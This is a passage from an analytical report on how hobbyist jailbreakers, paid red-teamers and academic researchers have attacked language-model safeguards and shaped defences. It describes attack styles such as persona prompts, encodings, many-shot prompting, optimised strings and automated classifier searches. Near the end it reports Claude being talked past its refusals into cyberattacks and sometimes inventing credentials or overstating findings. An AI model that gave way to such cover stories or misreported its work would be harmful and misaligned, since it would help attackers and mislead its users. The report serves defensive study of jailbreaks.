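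The contestants were also closer to hobbyists than Scale AI's red teamers were. Two of the paper's authors came from HackAPrompt, which had run a competition track with Pliny the Liberator. The paper describes entrants to open competitions as ranging from highly skilled to largely inexperienced. But fooling an agent with a planted note is only indirect evidence of skill at persuading a chatbot to answer a forbidden question.

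Nasr and colleagues also looked at how the software got through. It tried encodings, foreign languages, poems and fake system logs, among other things. At a glance, they saw no strategy that wasn't already in the research literature or on the internet. The software seems to have been good at recombining existing ideas, some of which hobbyists had been posting since ChatGPT's first weeks.

### Ten minutes for one system, seven hours for another

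Attack success rates are a poor measure of how much work an attack takes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*) measures the expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak. The institute had found one for every system it had tested. Its jailbreaks reliably produced answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, so they avoided most of the loss of accuracy that Nikolić and colleagues measured in other attacks.

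Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a member of the institute's team, gives further examples of how much the time varies:

| What differed | Easier target | Harder target |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, both on biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Requests put to the same model | About 10 minutes for other harmful subjects | About 5 hours for biological misuse |
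| Recent models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The ten-minute jailbreak in the first row used a weakness that was already public, so an attacker with the right forum post or paper might have broken the earlier system too. The institute's experts had to develop a new technique to break the later system. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop something similar.

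Davies uses these differences to explain why jailbreaking looks easy on X and hard in companies' reports. A company may put most of its effort into blocking requests about biological weapons and report how well the model resists them, while someone on X gets the same model to say something toxic within minutes. A launch-day screenshot of an insult or a drug recipe is therefore poor evidence that hobbyists can beat the safeguards the company worked on most.

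Models don't seem to become much safer just by becoming smarter. Using data from a public contest it ran with Gray Swan, the institute compared models' resistance to attacks on AI agents with their scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Differences in GPQA scores accounted for just under 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the improvements he has seen mainly to companies' investment in safeguards. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if it can decode text that a weaker monitoring system can't.

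The R² comes from contest entrants attacking agents, while the times in the table come from the institute's own experts. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric", and each row of the table compares only two results. The times also exclude the two years his team had spent building up attacks and the help it gets from working with developers.

For comparison, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours in total on Anthropic's public demonstration in 2025 and produced one clear universal jailbreak. This suggests that a few people with the right experience account for much of what a large crowd achieves. Because the systems were different, the comparison doesn't show that one expert is as effective as hundreds of hobbyists.

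The institute's 2026 work doesn't show a steady rise in the effort a jailbreak takes. Its universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 took six hours, compared with seven in the earlier test, but it concerned cyberattacks rather than biology. According to The Decoder, the jailbreak also worked when the model was acting as an agent over several steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version worked.

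The institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing GPT-5.6 before launch, some within hours, according to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a blog post by the security vendor Penligent that cites OpenAI's system card. OpenAI reportedly reproduced and mitigated those specific attacks.

### Automated search in 2026

In February 2026 the institute announced an automated attack of its own. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reports that the attack got past Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and GPT-5's input classifier, and that the resulting jailbreaks also worked on questions the software hadn't been given. The only information the software gets from each query is whether the classifier flagged it. According to the paper, no earlier public work had reported a successful automated attack on Anthropic models protected by Constitutional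 Classifiers, at least for the requests the classifiers were meant to block. The website of ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, lists the paper.

The attack on Anthropic's classifiers took 660,000 queries and cost $330. The one on GPT-5's took 800,000 queries and cost $210. People can't compete at this kind of search, because a person who typed a query every 30 seconds would need 5,500 hours to send 660,000, more than all the participants in Anthropic's 2024 bounty spent together.

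A hobbyist could afford $330, but probably couldn't send that many suspicious queries from an ordinary account without losing it. An attacker would have to spread them over many accounts or avoid notice some other way. The result is therefore more worrying as evidence about the classifiers alone than about a complete system with working account monitoring.

AI agents have also begun to design the attacks. The preprint *Claudini* (2026) describes giving coding agents such as Claude Code a library of existing attack algorithms, the results of earlier runs and a program for testing new ideas. The agents developed algorithms that beat more than 30 existing ones. Against gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model for classifying content, their attacks succeeded on up to 80% of the weapons-related queries held back for testing, compared with at most 50% for existing algorithms.

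These attacks need access to a model's internals, and the agents competed with other algorithms rather than people. The results show that AI can take over some of the researcher's job, but they are weaker evidence that it can replace someone who is good at breaking a chatbot through conversation.

Developers use automated search too. OpenAI searched for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 GPU, or about 80 years. If Penligent's account is right, the UK institute's experts still found jailbreaks within hours. But the automated search may already have helped OpenAI find and fix many others.

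The clearest evidence that software still benefits from human knowledge comes from FAR.AI's test of four leading models. Of the 1,500 attacks on each model, 1,000 were random combinations drawn from more than 60 public techniques, and experts guided the other 500. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* gives these counts of universal jailbreaks, to which the table adds success rates:

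| Model | From 1,000 random combinations | From 500 expert-guided combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |

An expert-guided combination was about 12 times as likely as a random one to work on Grok and about 26 times as likely on Gemini. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the accompanying preprint, reports that the expert-guided jailbreaks were also more likely to work in several fields at once. But neither method found a jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Fable 5. Much launch-day jailbreaking recombines public techniques, and that may no longer be enough to produce universal jailbreaks of the best-defended models in the areas their developers care about most.

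Automated search has reduced the human advantage in part, because software is now better at tasks where making a huge number of attempts helps and each attempt gives a clear signal, such as finding the edge of what a classifier will flag. Nobody seems to have shown that an AI agent can beat skilled jailbreakers at open-ended conversation with a guarded chatbot. People also designed the institute's attack, so some of the skill has moved from writing prompts to designing searches.

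Hobbyists can automate attacks too. Pliny claimed to have used several AI agents together against Fable 5. As agents become better and cheaper, it will make less sense to distinguish hobbyists from researchers by whether they automate their attacks.

### Which attackers do best against which targets

On a public chatbot that relies mainly on refusal training, hobbyists' attacks are usually strong enough. If an expert can break a model in ten minutes on a lightly defended subject, a more sophisticated method adds little except better measurement. PrompTrend's success rates of around 2% probably understate what hobbyists can do, because Gasmi and colleagues rewrote forum prompts mechanically and didn't adjust them after each failure. Researchers may have equally good attacks, but they rarely have a reason to publish them on the day a model is released.

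Professionals have the stronger record on systems with good classifiers. The UK institute has repeatedly broken such systems, by hand and with software, while most people who entered Anthropic's public demonstration failed to finish it. But Valen Tagliabue and the other winners got through all eight levels without the institute's resources. A few outsiders can evidently match professional attackers on these systems, even if the typical member of a jailbreaking forum can't.

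Published academic defences are the easiest target for researchers. Attack software that researchers adapt to a particular defence breaks most of these defences, and people have broken the rest of those they tried. Hobbyists have little reason to attack a defence that protects no product they use. The researchers who invent a defence are therefore best placed to find its weaknesses, and Nasr and colleagues advise them to spend some time attacking it by hand before they publish.

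## Whose work has changed safeguards more?

Attack research has probably done more to change how safeguards work, while hobbyists have brought about quicker fixes and supplied many of the prompts that researchers later studied. Developers rarely explain why they changed a safeguard, so the quality of the evidence matters in each case. Sometimes the developer says that it acted on outside work. More often, the only evidence is that a safeguard changed soon after an attack appeared, in a way that would counter it. Sometimes the only evidence is a claim by the people who would get the credit.

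### Patches to specific prompts

The best documented patch of a hobbyist jailbreak is the one for Pliny's GPT-4o prompt of May 2024. VentureBeat reported the patch, but OpenAI didn't publish what it had changed, so the evidence is mainly timing. Timing is also the main evidence that the November 2023 ChatGPT update responded to the prompts Shen and colleagues had collected, most of which stopped working reliably afterward. OpenAI may have trained against those prompts, or it may have made the model more cautious in general. BT6 claims more than 4,000 reported vulnerabilities, which would far outweigh both cases if confirmed.

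Attack research has a better documented case of changing safeguards. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, published in April 2024, Anil, Durmus and colleagues studied an attack that fills a prompt with invented examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. The attack grew steadily stronger as they added examples, up to hundreds. Prompts that long had become possible only because developers had increased the amount of text a model could read at once. Anthropic warned other developers before publication and added mitigations to its own systems. One, which classified and altered the prompt before the model saw it, cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% in one test.

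In this case the developer says what it did and gives a number, but it also employed many of the researchers, so the case is better evidence for the influence of attack research than for the influence of outsiders. Neither group prompted the fastest well-documented patch, the retrained Fable 5 classifier. The Amazon researchers whose work led to it were not hobbyists, and they wrote a private report rather than a paper.

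The two kinds of patch also differ in how much the developer learns. A prompt posted on X shows that one wording works. Anil and colleagues measured how success changed with the number of examples, so a developer could test a fix against short and long versions of the attack. Without that information, a developer may block the wording but not the technique. This seems to have happened in 2023, when changing a tenth of the words in the most effective forum prompts made them work again.

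### What developers test against

Developers publish system cards, which report on a model's abilities and safety tests, with most major releases. These cards are the best public record of which attacks a developer takes seriously. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), for an early model trained to reason before answering, is unusually informative. It describes four tests, which used jailbreaks found in ChatGPT traffic, publicly known jailbreaks applied to OpenAI's standard set of forbidden requests, jailbreaks from human red teamers, and the academic benchmark StrongREJECT.

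This is good evidence that hobbyists influenced a developer's tests, although "publicly known" could also include prompts from papers. OpenAI named StrongREJECT and cited its paper but did not credit the people who wrote the public prompts. Some of those people may have contributed to both tests, because Souly and colleagues took several of the jailbreaks they studied from JailbreakChat and social media.

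The scores in the o1 system card are less useful than the list of tests. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, thezvi complained that OpenAI had tested a different version of the model from the one it released. OpenAI did warn that exact results for the released model might vary slightly.

By the following year, OpenAI had dropped two of the four tests, the separate tests for public jailbreaks and for jailbreaks from ChatGPT traffic. For its o3 and o4-mini models, it listed only StrongREJECT and the prompts from human red teaming.

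OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes attacks written by other AI models, including GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated red-teaming agent. OpenAI told these models to jailbreak earlier GPT models and assembled the results into a fixed set of prompts on biology, violence and cyberattacks. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, to check that Astra had not merely learned to recognise one attacker's patterns.

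Astra refused 97.3% of the high-risk biology attacks, compared with 5.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 94.7% of the moderate violence attacks, compared with 21.6% for Sol. The attackers had designed these prompts to break earlier models, so Sol's low scores are weak evidence of how it handled ordinary jailbreakers. OpenAI ran the tests without its classifiers, so the tests measured only refusal training.

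A second set of tests is closer to what hobbyists do. An attacker model converses with Astra and adapts its approach to the replies. If the attacker gets *n* attempts, Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This scoring accounts for the advantage a crowd of jailbreakers has in being able to make many attempts.

| OpenAI model | Jailbreak tests in the card | Where the attacks came from |
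|---|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 | Four tests of known jailbreaks | ChatGPT traffic, public jailbreaks, human red teamers, StrongREJECT |
| o3 and o4-mini, 2025 | Two tests of known jailbreaks | Human red teamers, StrongREJECT |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | A fixed set, adaptive conversations, reruns of old jailbreaks and searches for new ones | Attacker models, earlier testing, OpenAI's red team, four private firms |

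The old jailbreaks that OpenAI reruns may still include hobbyists' prompts. OpenAI found no material worsening on these, and previously reported cyber jailbreaks no longer produced a working exploit that met its criteria. OpenAI doesn't say who reported the cyber jailbreaks, which could have come from bounty participants, government testers or people on X, so at most the timing is consistent with hobbyists having prompted the change.

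In the Astra card, the contribution of outside jailbreakers is clearest in the prompt injection results. OpenAI reports that Gray Swan tested the model with 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 Arena contests. The estimated chance that an attack would succeed at least once in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra. Some of those attacks must have come from professionals, but a contest entrant who started out as a hobbyist can now contribute to a result in OpenAI's own safety report, although the credit goes to Gray Swan.

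Anthropic's recent cards give less detail about where attacks come from. In the executive summary for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic describes the model's cyber safeguards as comparably robust to those on Fable 5.1 but doesn't identify the attacks behind that judgment. The Fable 5.1 card separates internal tests of the safeguards from external ones. In the same card, Anthropic says it hires workers through data companies for adversarial testing and other tasks. These workers have no public profile, and some may well have spent more hours attacking Claude than most members of a jailbreaking forum.

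One outside event, the dispute over Fable 5, has visibly affected both cards. Anthropic reports that it found no "critical" jailbreak of either model, a rating from the severity scale it drafted after that dispute.

### What became of the persona prompts

"Do Anything Now" and similar prompts are the best example of hobbyists' work reaching developers through research. In early 2023, people on Reddit knew that asking ChatGPT to play a character without rules often worked, but they had no general explanation for why. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt offered one that year in *Jailbroken*, a peer-reviewed paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They tested popular prompts from JailbreakChat alongside their own attacks and attributed the successes to two weaknesses in how developers train models.

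"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" calls one weakness competing objectives. A developer trains a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims are usually compatible, but a jailbreaker can write a prompt that makes them conflict. In a persona prompt, the user gives the model detailed instructions for playing a character who never refuses, so the model can't both follow the instructions and decline. Prompts that forbid the usual refusal phrases exploit the same conflict.

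The other weakness is mismatched generalisation. A model learns to read rare languages, codes and odd formats from the text in its initial training, but its later safety training covers a much narrower range. It may therefore understand an encoded request without having learned to refuse requests in that form. Hobbyists had found this weakness by experimenting with ciphers and misspellings.

The explanation was useful because it predicted new attacks. Wei and colleagues designed prompts that exploited both weaknesses and worked better than those from JailbreakChat. For every request in a collection drawn from developers' red-teaming sets, at least one of the new attacks succeeded. A forum user could have found the same combinations by chance, but a developer reading the paper could work out in advance which others to test.

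The paper also contains a hint that developers were already responding to hobbyists. Role-play prompts from JailbreakChat failed on Anthropic's Claude 1.3, while several of Wei and colleagues' own attacks succeeded. They suspected that Anthropic had trained the model specifically against role-play. The prompts had been public for months, so Anthropic could have trained on them, but its red team also knew about role-play and could have supplied the training examples.

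Wei and colleagues argued from these two weaknesses that making models larger would not solve the problem. A larger model trained with the same aims would still have to balance them, and it would learn more codes and languages that its safety training had not covered. They concluded that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect. This standard is hard to meet for a developer that wants a small, cheap classifier, because an attacker can look for a disguise that only the large model can interpret.

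Persona prompts appear in later documents mostly as attacks to guard against by default. OpenAI used public jailbreaks to test o1, and Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic used "Do Anything Now" in their Constitutional Classifiers paper to explain what a universal jailbreak is. The old prompts helped set a minimum standard for new safeguards, although neither company has described a particular safeguard as a response to a particular persona prompt.

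### Training data that goes out of date

Public jailbreaks are also useful for training a classifier, but that training loses its value over time. Piet and colleagues measured how quickly this happens, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. They took these from archived copies of JailbreakChat, the jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' collection and a set of ordinary chatbot conversations.

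A detector trained only on the first month's prompts missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. It missed more because people's prompts had changed as they looked for ways around ChatGPT's own safeguards. They were not trying to beat this detector, which did not exist at the time.

Each week, Piet and colleagues had their detector label the new prompts, then retrained it as if those labels were correct. With the detector set to block one harmless request in a thousand, this cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%. It worked as well as having people label all the earlier data each week, because most new jailbreaks resembled recent ones closely enough for the detector to catch them and learn from the small differences.

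The method fails when somebody invents a truly different kind of attack. The detector labels the attack harmless and is then trained on that wrong label in the next round. For these cases, Piet and colleagues built a separate tool that automates what visitors to JailbreakChat did by hand. It separates the suspected jailbreak from the request inside it, substitutes other requests known to be harmful, and checks whether a model answers them. The tool missed 4.1% of working jailbreaks and blocked 1% of harmless requests, which is too many for most products. But it caught some kinds of attack that the retrained detector missed, so the researchers suggest using it to alert human analysts.

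These results come from simulated traffic. Piet and colleagues used votes to decide how often each JailbreakChat prompt appeared on a given day. A popular prompt could keep its votes after it stopped working, which may make the change in prompts look slower than it was. They also assumed that attackers would not adapt to the detector, and they left out attacks spread over several messages. Both the fixed and the retrained detector would probably do worse against determined attackers.

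In *Rapid Response*, a 2024 preprint, Peng, Michael and colleagues tested how much a developer could learn from a single example of a jailbreak. They used a language model to write many variations of an observed jailbreak and apply them to different harmful requests, a step they call proliferation, then trained an input classifier on the results. With one example of each attack strategy, their best version cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240, and that of attacks that differed from the examples by a factor of more than 15.

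If an attack worked half the time, a 240-fold cut would reduce that to about 0.2%, and a 15-fold cut to about 3.3%. The second figure is more relevant to forums, where people start rewording a prompt as soon as it stops working. But the attacks in the study came largely from published research, including PAIR and Crescendo, so the numbers don't measure how well the method works against a crowd of hobbyists.

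Anthropic has since described using much the same method in a product. When it announced stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it mentioned generating synthetic jailbreaks that resembled ones it had discovered and training a new classifier on them. It is a safe inference that the method came from this preprint, because several of the preprint's authors worked at Anthropic or with its staff. The repair to Fable 5's classifier similarly started from one reported technique.

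Proliferation makes a single post by a hobbyist more valuable, because a developer that could once block only the posted wording can now use the post to generate hundreds of similar jailbreaks. It also gives people who want their techniques to keep working more reason to keep them secret, because the developer needs an example before it can use the method.

### What became of the optimised strings

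The strings that Zou, Wang and colleagues generated with GCG in July 2023 had a more direct effect on research. The team told the main developers about their results before publication and expected some of the published examples to stop working. Blocking those examples would have been a shallow patch, like the ones hobbyists prompt, because anybody with suitable hardware could run the software again and get a new string. Researchers therefore set out to stop the whole class of attacks.

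An early idea was to reject text that looks like gibberish. A language model can estimate how likely each token is, given the ones before it. For a text of *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, a standard measure called perplexity is

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

If every token had a probability of one in 20, the perplexity would be 20, and at one in 5,000 it would be 5,000. Ordinary sentences score low and GCG's strings score very high, so a filter can catch the strings with a threshold. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this and other simple measures in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, a preprint that appeared within weeks. The filter may also block harmless text that is improbable, such as a serial number or a fragment of computer code. A persona prompt written in fluent English passes easily.

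*SmoothLLM*, an October 2023 preprint by Robey, Wong and colleagues, described a defence based on how easily small changes break the optimised strings. The system makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and refuses the request if most copies lead the model to refuse. A language model can still understand an ordinary question with a few typing errors, but the same errors usually make an optimised string ineffective. The defence brought GCG's success rate below 1% on several models, though it required running the model several times for each request.

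A later defence, described in the 2024 paper *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, changed the model itself. Zou and other researchers trained models so that their internal activity becomes disordered when they start to produce harmful material. Even if an attacker finds a string that prevents a refusal, the reply should collapse into nonsense. Zou had also led the work on GCG, an attack this defence was meant to stop.

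None of these defences solved the problem, and Nasr and colleagues' adapted attacks broke even Circuit Breakers. There is little sign that developers adopted perplexity filters or SmoothLLM in commercial chatbots. GCG influenced academic papers much more than products, judging by the specific defences it inspired.

GCG's wider influence is easier to see in how developers now work. OpenAI trained Astra against attacks from its own automated agents, tested it with attackers held back from training, and credits this training for Astra's greater robustness. GCG had shown that software could keep generating new attacks and that some would transfer from one model to another, which made a fixed list of old prompts look inadequate. The timing is consistent with GCG having influenced developers, but *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, a DeepMind paper from February 2022, had described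 using one language model to attack another before ChatGPT existed. GCG therefore did not originate this approach, though it probably made it more urgent.

GCG also had an effect through its creators. Two of them, Kolter and Fredrikson, founded Gray Swan, and OpenAI now reports the company's tests in a system card. Few academic papers have led so directly to a developer's evaluations. Hobbyists took part in the testing as Arena contestants.

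Few people seem to have used the attack itself. Piet and colleagues left optimised strings out of their main dataset because such attacks were less common in practice, were expensive to run and required more expertise. An ordinary role-play prompt that thousands of people could paste into ChatGPT was the larger misuse problem in 2023.

### How paid jailbreakers shaped Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best case for paid jailbreakers' influence on safeguards, because the company published papers about the system before and after making major changes to it. The system is named after its "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what users may and may not ask about. In the version that Sharma and colleagues described in 2025, a language model uses the list to write many harmful and harmless requests and replies. The harmless chemistry examples might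 include household cleaning and school experiments, so that the classifier doesn't learn to block the whole subject.

Before training the classifiers, the researchers made the examples more varied by translating some into other languages and rewriting others in the style of known jailbreaks. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can add it to the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

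Jailbreakers had thus influenced the system before Anthropic paid anyone to attack it, since someone had to have devised the known styles. Anthropic says it used those styles, which is strong evidence that jailbreak techniques as a whole influenced safeguards through training data. But it pooled techniques from forums with those from papers, and many had appeared in both, so nobody can divide the credit between the forums and the papers.

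The invitation-only bounty of 2024 then made modest but documented contributions by exposing faults in Anthropic's grading and giving the researchers realistic attacks to replay against different versions of the system.

Anthropic made a more important change in the successor by replacing the two classifiers with one that scores each reply together with its prompt. This "exchange classifier" was meant to catch replies disguised with code words, and it cut successful jailbreak attempts by more than half in human red teaming.

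Replacing dangerous words with harmless ones was among the most successful strategies in Anthropic's public demonstration of February 2025. The later redesign addresses that strategy. Anthropic describes the weakness by type of attack without identifying the attackers, so only the dates and the resemblance link the redesign to any of the four winning entries. The link to paid jailbreakers in general is stronger, because Anthropic says that people attacked both designs, and it used the results to decide that the new one was better.

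The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing power, which is a problem when it has to check every conversation. Cunningham and colleagues solved this with a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more compute-intensive classifier. If the first classifier flags 50,000 exchanges out of a million, the second checks only 5% of the traffic. The first can also flag too many exchanges without causing needless refusals, because a flag no longer means a refusal.

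Cunningham and colleagues also used linear probes. While a model reads and writes, it produces long lists of numbers that represent what it is processing. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight learned in training and adds up the results to get a score. This takes very little extra computation, because the model has already produced the numbers. They combined probes with classifiers that read the text, so an attacker has to find wording that gets past the text classifier without producing internal numbers that the probe would flag.

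The final system used one-fortieth as much compute as the plain exchange classifier. If Anthropic measured both changes from comparable starting points, that is about 4% of what the original pair used. The researchers tested it with more than 1,700 hours of red teaming.

The cascade and the probes came from researchers who were trying to make a robust system affordable, and as far as the papers show, no jailbreaker suggested either. Jailbreakers showed which cheaper designs would fail, and a company can't cut costs safely unless it can measure robustness.

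OpenAI has built a similar system. Starting with GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity and pause a reply while another system checks it. Suspicious material goes to a slower monitor that reasons about OpenAI's rules. Anthropic had published its probe-based design months earlier, so OpenAI could have drawn on it, but OpenAI was already using a two-stage monitor and does not credit Anthropic's paper. Since both companies faced the same costs, they could easily have arrived at the same solution independently.

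### Who else could have caused these changes?

Developers had red teams before jailbreaking became a hobby. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, Anthropic researchers published *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, with a dataset of 38,961 attacks by paid crowd workers. Some safeguard changes that look like responses to jailbreaks posted on Reddit may have come from this kind of work.

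Internal testers also have access and computing power that outsiders can't match. OpenAI let much of its red team read Astra's private reasoning and the policies behind its safeguards, so the testers could see why an attack had failed. One part of its automated testing used an estimated 200,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor or equivalent, about 23 years on one processor. The automated testing found new jailbreaks that helped with writing exploits, and OpenAI added mitigations. Four private firms then attacked the model with more information than ordinary users get. They reported no jailbreak that both got past OpenAI's policies and left the model capable enough to be dangerous.

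If internal teams find most of the serious flaws, a developer may learn nothing new from a public jailbreak. The jailbreak could still lead the developer to fix the flaw sooner, since a fix is harder to postpone when reporters are writing about the problem. There is almost no record of this influence outside the company.

Developers can also learn from live traffic, without reading Reddit. OpenAI used jailbreaks from ChatGPT in its o1 tests, and for Astra it used real conversations to train the model on biology and to test its misuse monitor. It also built practice tasks for cyber safety from real users' activity.

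But hobbyists produce some of that traffic. When somebody copies a prompt from Discord into ChatGPT, OpenAI records it as production data and may describe it that way in a later system card. The abuse-monitoring explanation therefore partly overlaps with the hobbyist one. The published record doesn't show by how much, and OpenAI might not know either, because its logs don't identify who originally wrote a prompt.

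Government testers have a stronger claim to having prompted specific fixes. The US and UK institutes both tested a version of o1 before release, although OpenAI left their evaluations out of the model's system card. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI reportedly reproduced and mitigated the UK institute's jailbreaks before launch. When a developer already has a working universal jailbreak and transcripts from a government laboratory, a hobbyist's screenshot of the same problem adds little.

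These explanations weaken the case for hobbyists more than the case for attack research. Methods such as proliferation and the exchange classifier have published descriptions and measurements, often co-written by the developer's staff. A hobbyist's influence on a particular change usually has to be inferred from timing, even though several other groups were attacking the same model in the same month.

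### Hobbyists and researchers compared

Hobbyists have been faster and discovered the early persona prompts, but research has contributed more to defences that still work when an attack is reworded. Much of that research happened inside AI companies, so academic papers alone have not driven the changes. Paid jailbreaking has its own column below because it draws on people from both groups and gives the developer complete transcripts instead of screenshots.

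| | Hobbyists posting in public | Paid jailbreakers | Attack research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Often within hours of a release | Days to months, often before release | Usually months, though some researchers warn developers before they publish |
| Reproducibility | Varies, with failures seldom recorded | High for the developer, which has the transcripts, but low for outsiders | Usually highest, with a stated method and success rates |
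| Generality | Mostly one prompt or family at a time | Depends on what the programme pays for | Often a whole class of attacks, though many tests use old or small models |
| Credit | Rare in system cards, despite fame on X | Occasional for winners, while firms and platforms get most of the rest | Citations, and sometimes a job or a company |
| Kind of change | Quick patches, public test prompts, examples for training | Choice between designs, discovery of weak points, better grading | Explanations, benchmarks, training methods, new defences |
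| Best evidence of influence | OpenAI says that it tested o1 on public jailbreaks | Anthropic says that human attacks showed the exchange classifier to be better | Anthropic says that it put mitigations in place for many-shot jailbreaking |

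## Does publishing jailbreaks do more good than harm?

Publishing a jailbreak can push a developer to fix it sooner, but anyone can use the jailbreak until then. Whether publishing is worthwhile depends mostly on what the jailbreak unlocks and how fast the developer can act. Posting a prompt that gets a chatbot to write obscene lyrics risks little, but posting one that gets reliable help with a weapon is very hard to defend, even if the developer has ignored a private report.

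### The case for publishing, and the replies

Jailbreakers who publish often complain that private reports get them nowhere, and they have a point. Pliny reportedly started posting techniques for this reason. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to the safety address of xAI, now called SpaceXAI. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, he attached screenshots of the model's replies, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated response. The two also tried the feedback tools in Google's products. They got no acknowledgment after using the thumbs-down button, and they could only complain about a single reply, not describe a method.

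They suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of the silence, because somebody could later use a company's record of a risk as evidence of negligence. That is plausible, but they have no evidence that it explains any particular company's behaviour.

A public post also reaches every affected developer at once. Longpre and Appel (2025) write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many researchers don't report the flaws they find, or tell only one developer when several have the same problem. The non-disclosure agreements that come with bounties make this worse, because it is unclear whether a participant may warn a second company about a jailbreak that also works on its model.

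But a company's silence doesn't justify publishing the prompt. Ten months after his email, Barton-Cooper publicly described what he had found and how the company had responded, without revealing the method. This embarrasses the company without helping anyone build a weapon, though it may put less pressure on the company than a working prompt would, because reporters and customers can't try it themselves.

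Another argument for publication is that it shows the public how weak safeguards are. Without outside evidence, customers would have to rely on what developers say about their own products. However, independent testers can supply this evidence without publishing prompts. The UK AI Security Institute publishes how long its experts took to break a system, but not the methods they used. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a public tracker from Gray Swan, which found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. A buyer choosing between models learns more from a comparison like this than from a single prompt.

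The drawback is that readers have to trust the tester. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings, but it also sells services to some of the developers it ranks. Anyone can check a published prompt, at least until the developer blocks it.

Jailbreakers also argue that criminals will find the methods anyway. According to the notes for Latent Space's podcast with Pliny and John V, attacks that span several messages were obvious to hackers years before academics wrote about them. People do discover methods independently, and a skilled criminal may not need the ones posted on Reddit.

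An unskilled attacker benefits much more from a published jailbreak than a skilled one, because copying a technique doesn't take the ability needed to find it. The UK institute's jailbreak using a public weakness took ten minutes, while one that needed a new technique took seven hours, though better safeguards may account for part of the gap. A published prompt removes the need for those hours of work, which are a serious obstacle for someone who doesn't know where to start.

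Publication also doesn't reliably lead to a complete fix. The bounty company 0DIN tried its catalogue of known jailbreaks on successive Claude models. It counted 130 that worked on Opus 4.7 and 11 that worked on Fable 5 before Anthropic cut the test short by suspending access. 0DIN sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to stress the 11 that still worked. The drop suggests that developers learn from known techniques, whoever reported them. But anyone who saved a published jailbreak can keep using it if it still works on the next model.

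Fixing a jailbreak may also make the model less useful to ordinary users. *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, reported that Fable 5 balked at bland patent questions because the patents covered pharmaceutical products, and that it seemed "even touchier" after its return in July. This is one lawyer's impression, and the questions seem more likely to have triggered the biology safeguards than the retrained cyber classifier. Anthropic did acknowledge that the retraining blocked harmless coding requests more often, but that fix followed a private report. Any jailbreak that alarms a developer can lead to overblocking, but a public one makes it harder for the developer to take the time for a careful fix.

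### What is known about misuse

If published jailbreaks do much harm, some of it should appear in reports of real attacks. Several such reports describe attackers getting past a commercial model's safeguards, but they rarely establish where the attackers learned to do it.

Anthropic's threat intelligence report of August 2025 described a criminal who used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. The criminal gave the agent a file of instructions that presented the work as authorised security testing. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a larger operation by a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about thirty targets and got into a few of them. It split the attack into small tasks that looked innocent on their own, and told Claude that it was working for a security firm on defensive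 tests. Claude sometimes invented credentials or overstated what it had found, so the attackers had to check its work.

Bloomberg reported in February 2026, citing the security company Gambit, that a hacker had used Claude to steal data from Mexican government agencies. The hacker claimed to be working on a bug bounty. Claude objected to some of the instructions, so the hacker stopped arguing and supplied a detailed playbook, which worked.

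These attackers apparently wrote their own cover stories. They didn't need a template from Discord, because pretending to be a security tester is an obvious thing to try on a model that helps security testers. This supports the claim that criminals will find jailbreaks even if nobody publishes them, at least for cyberattacks.

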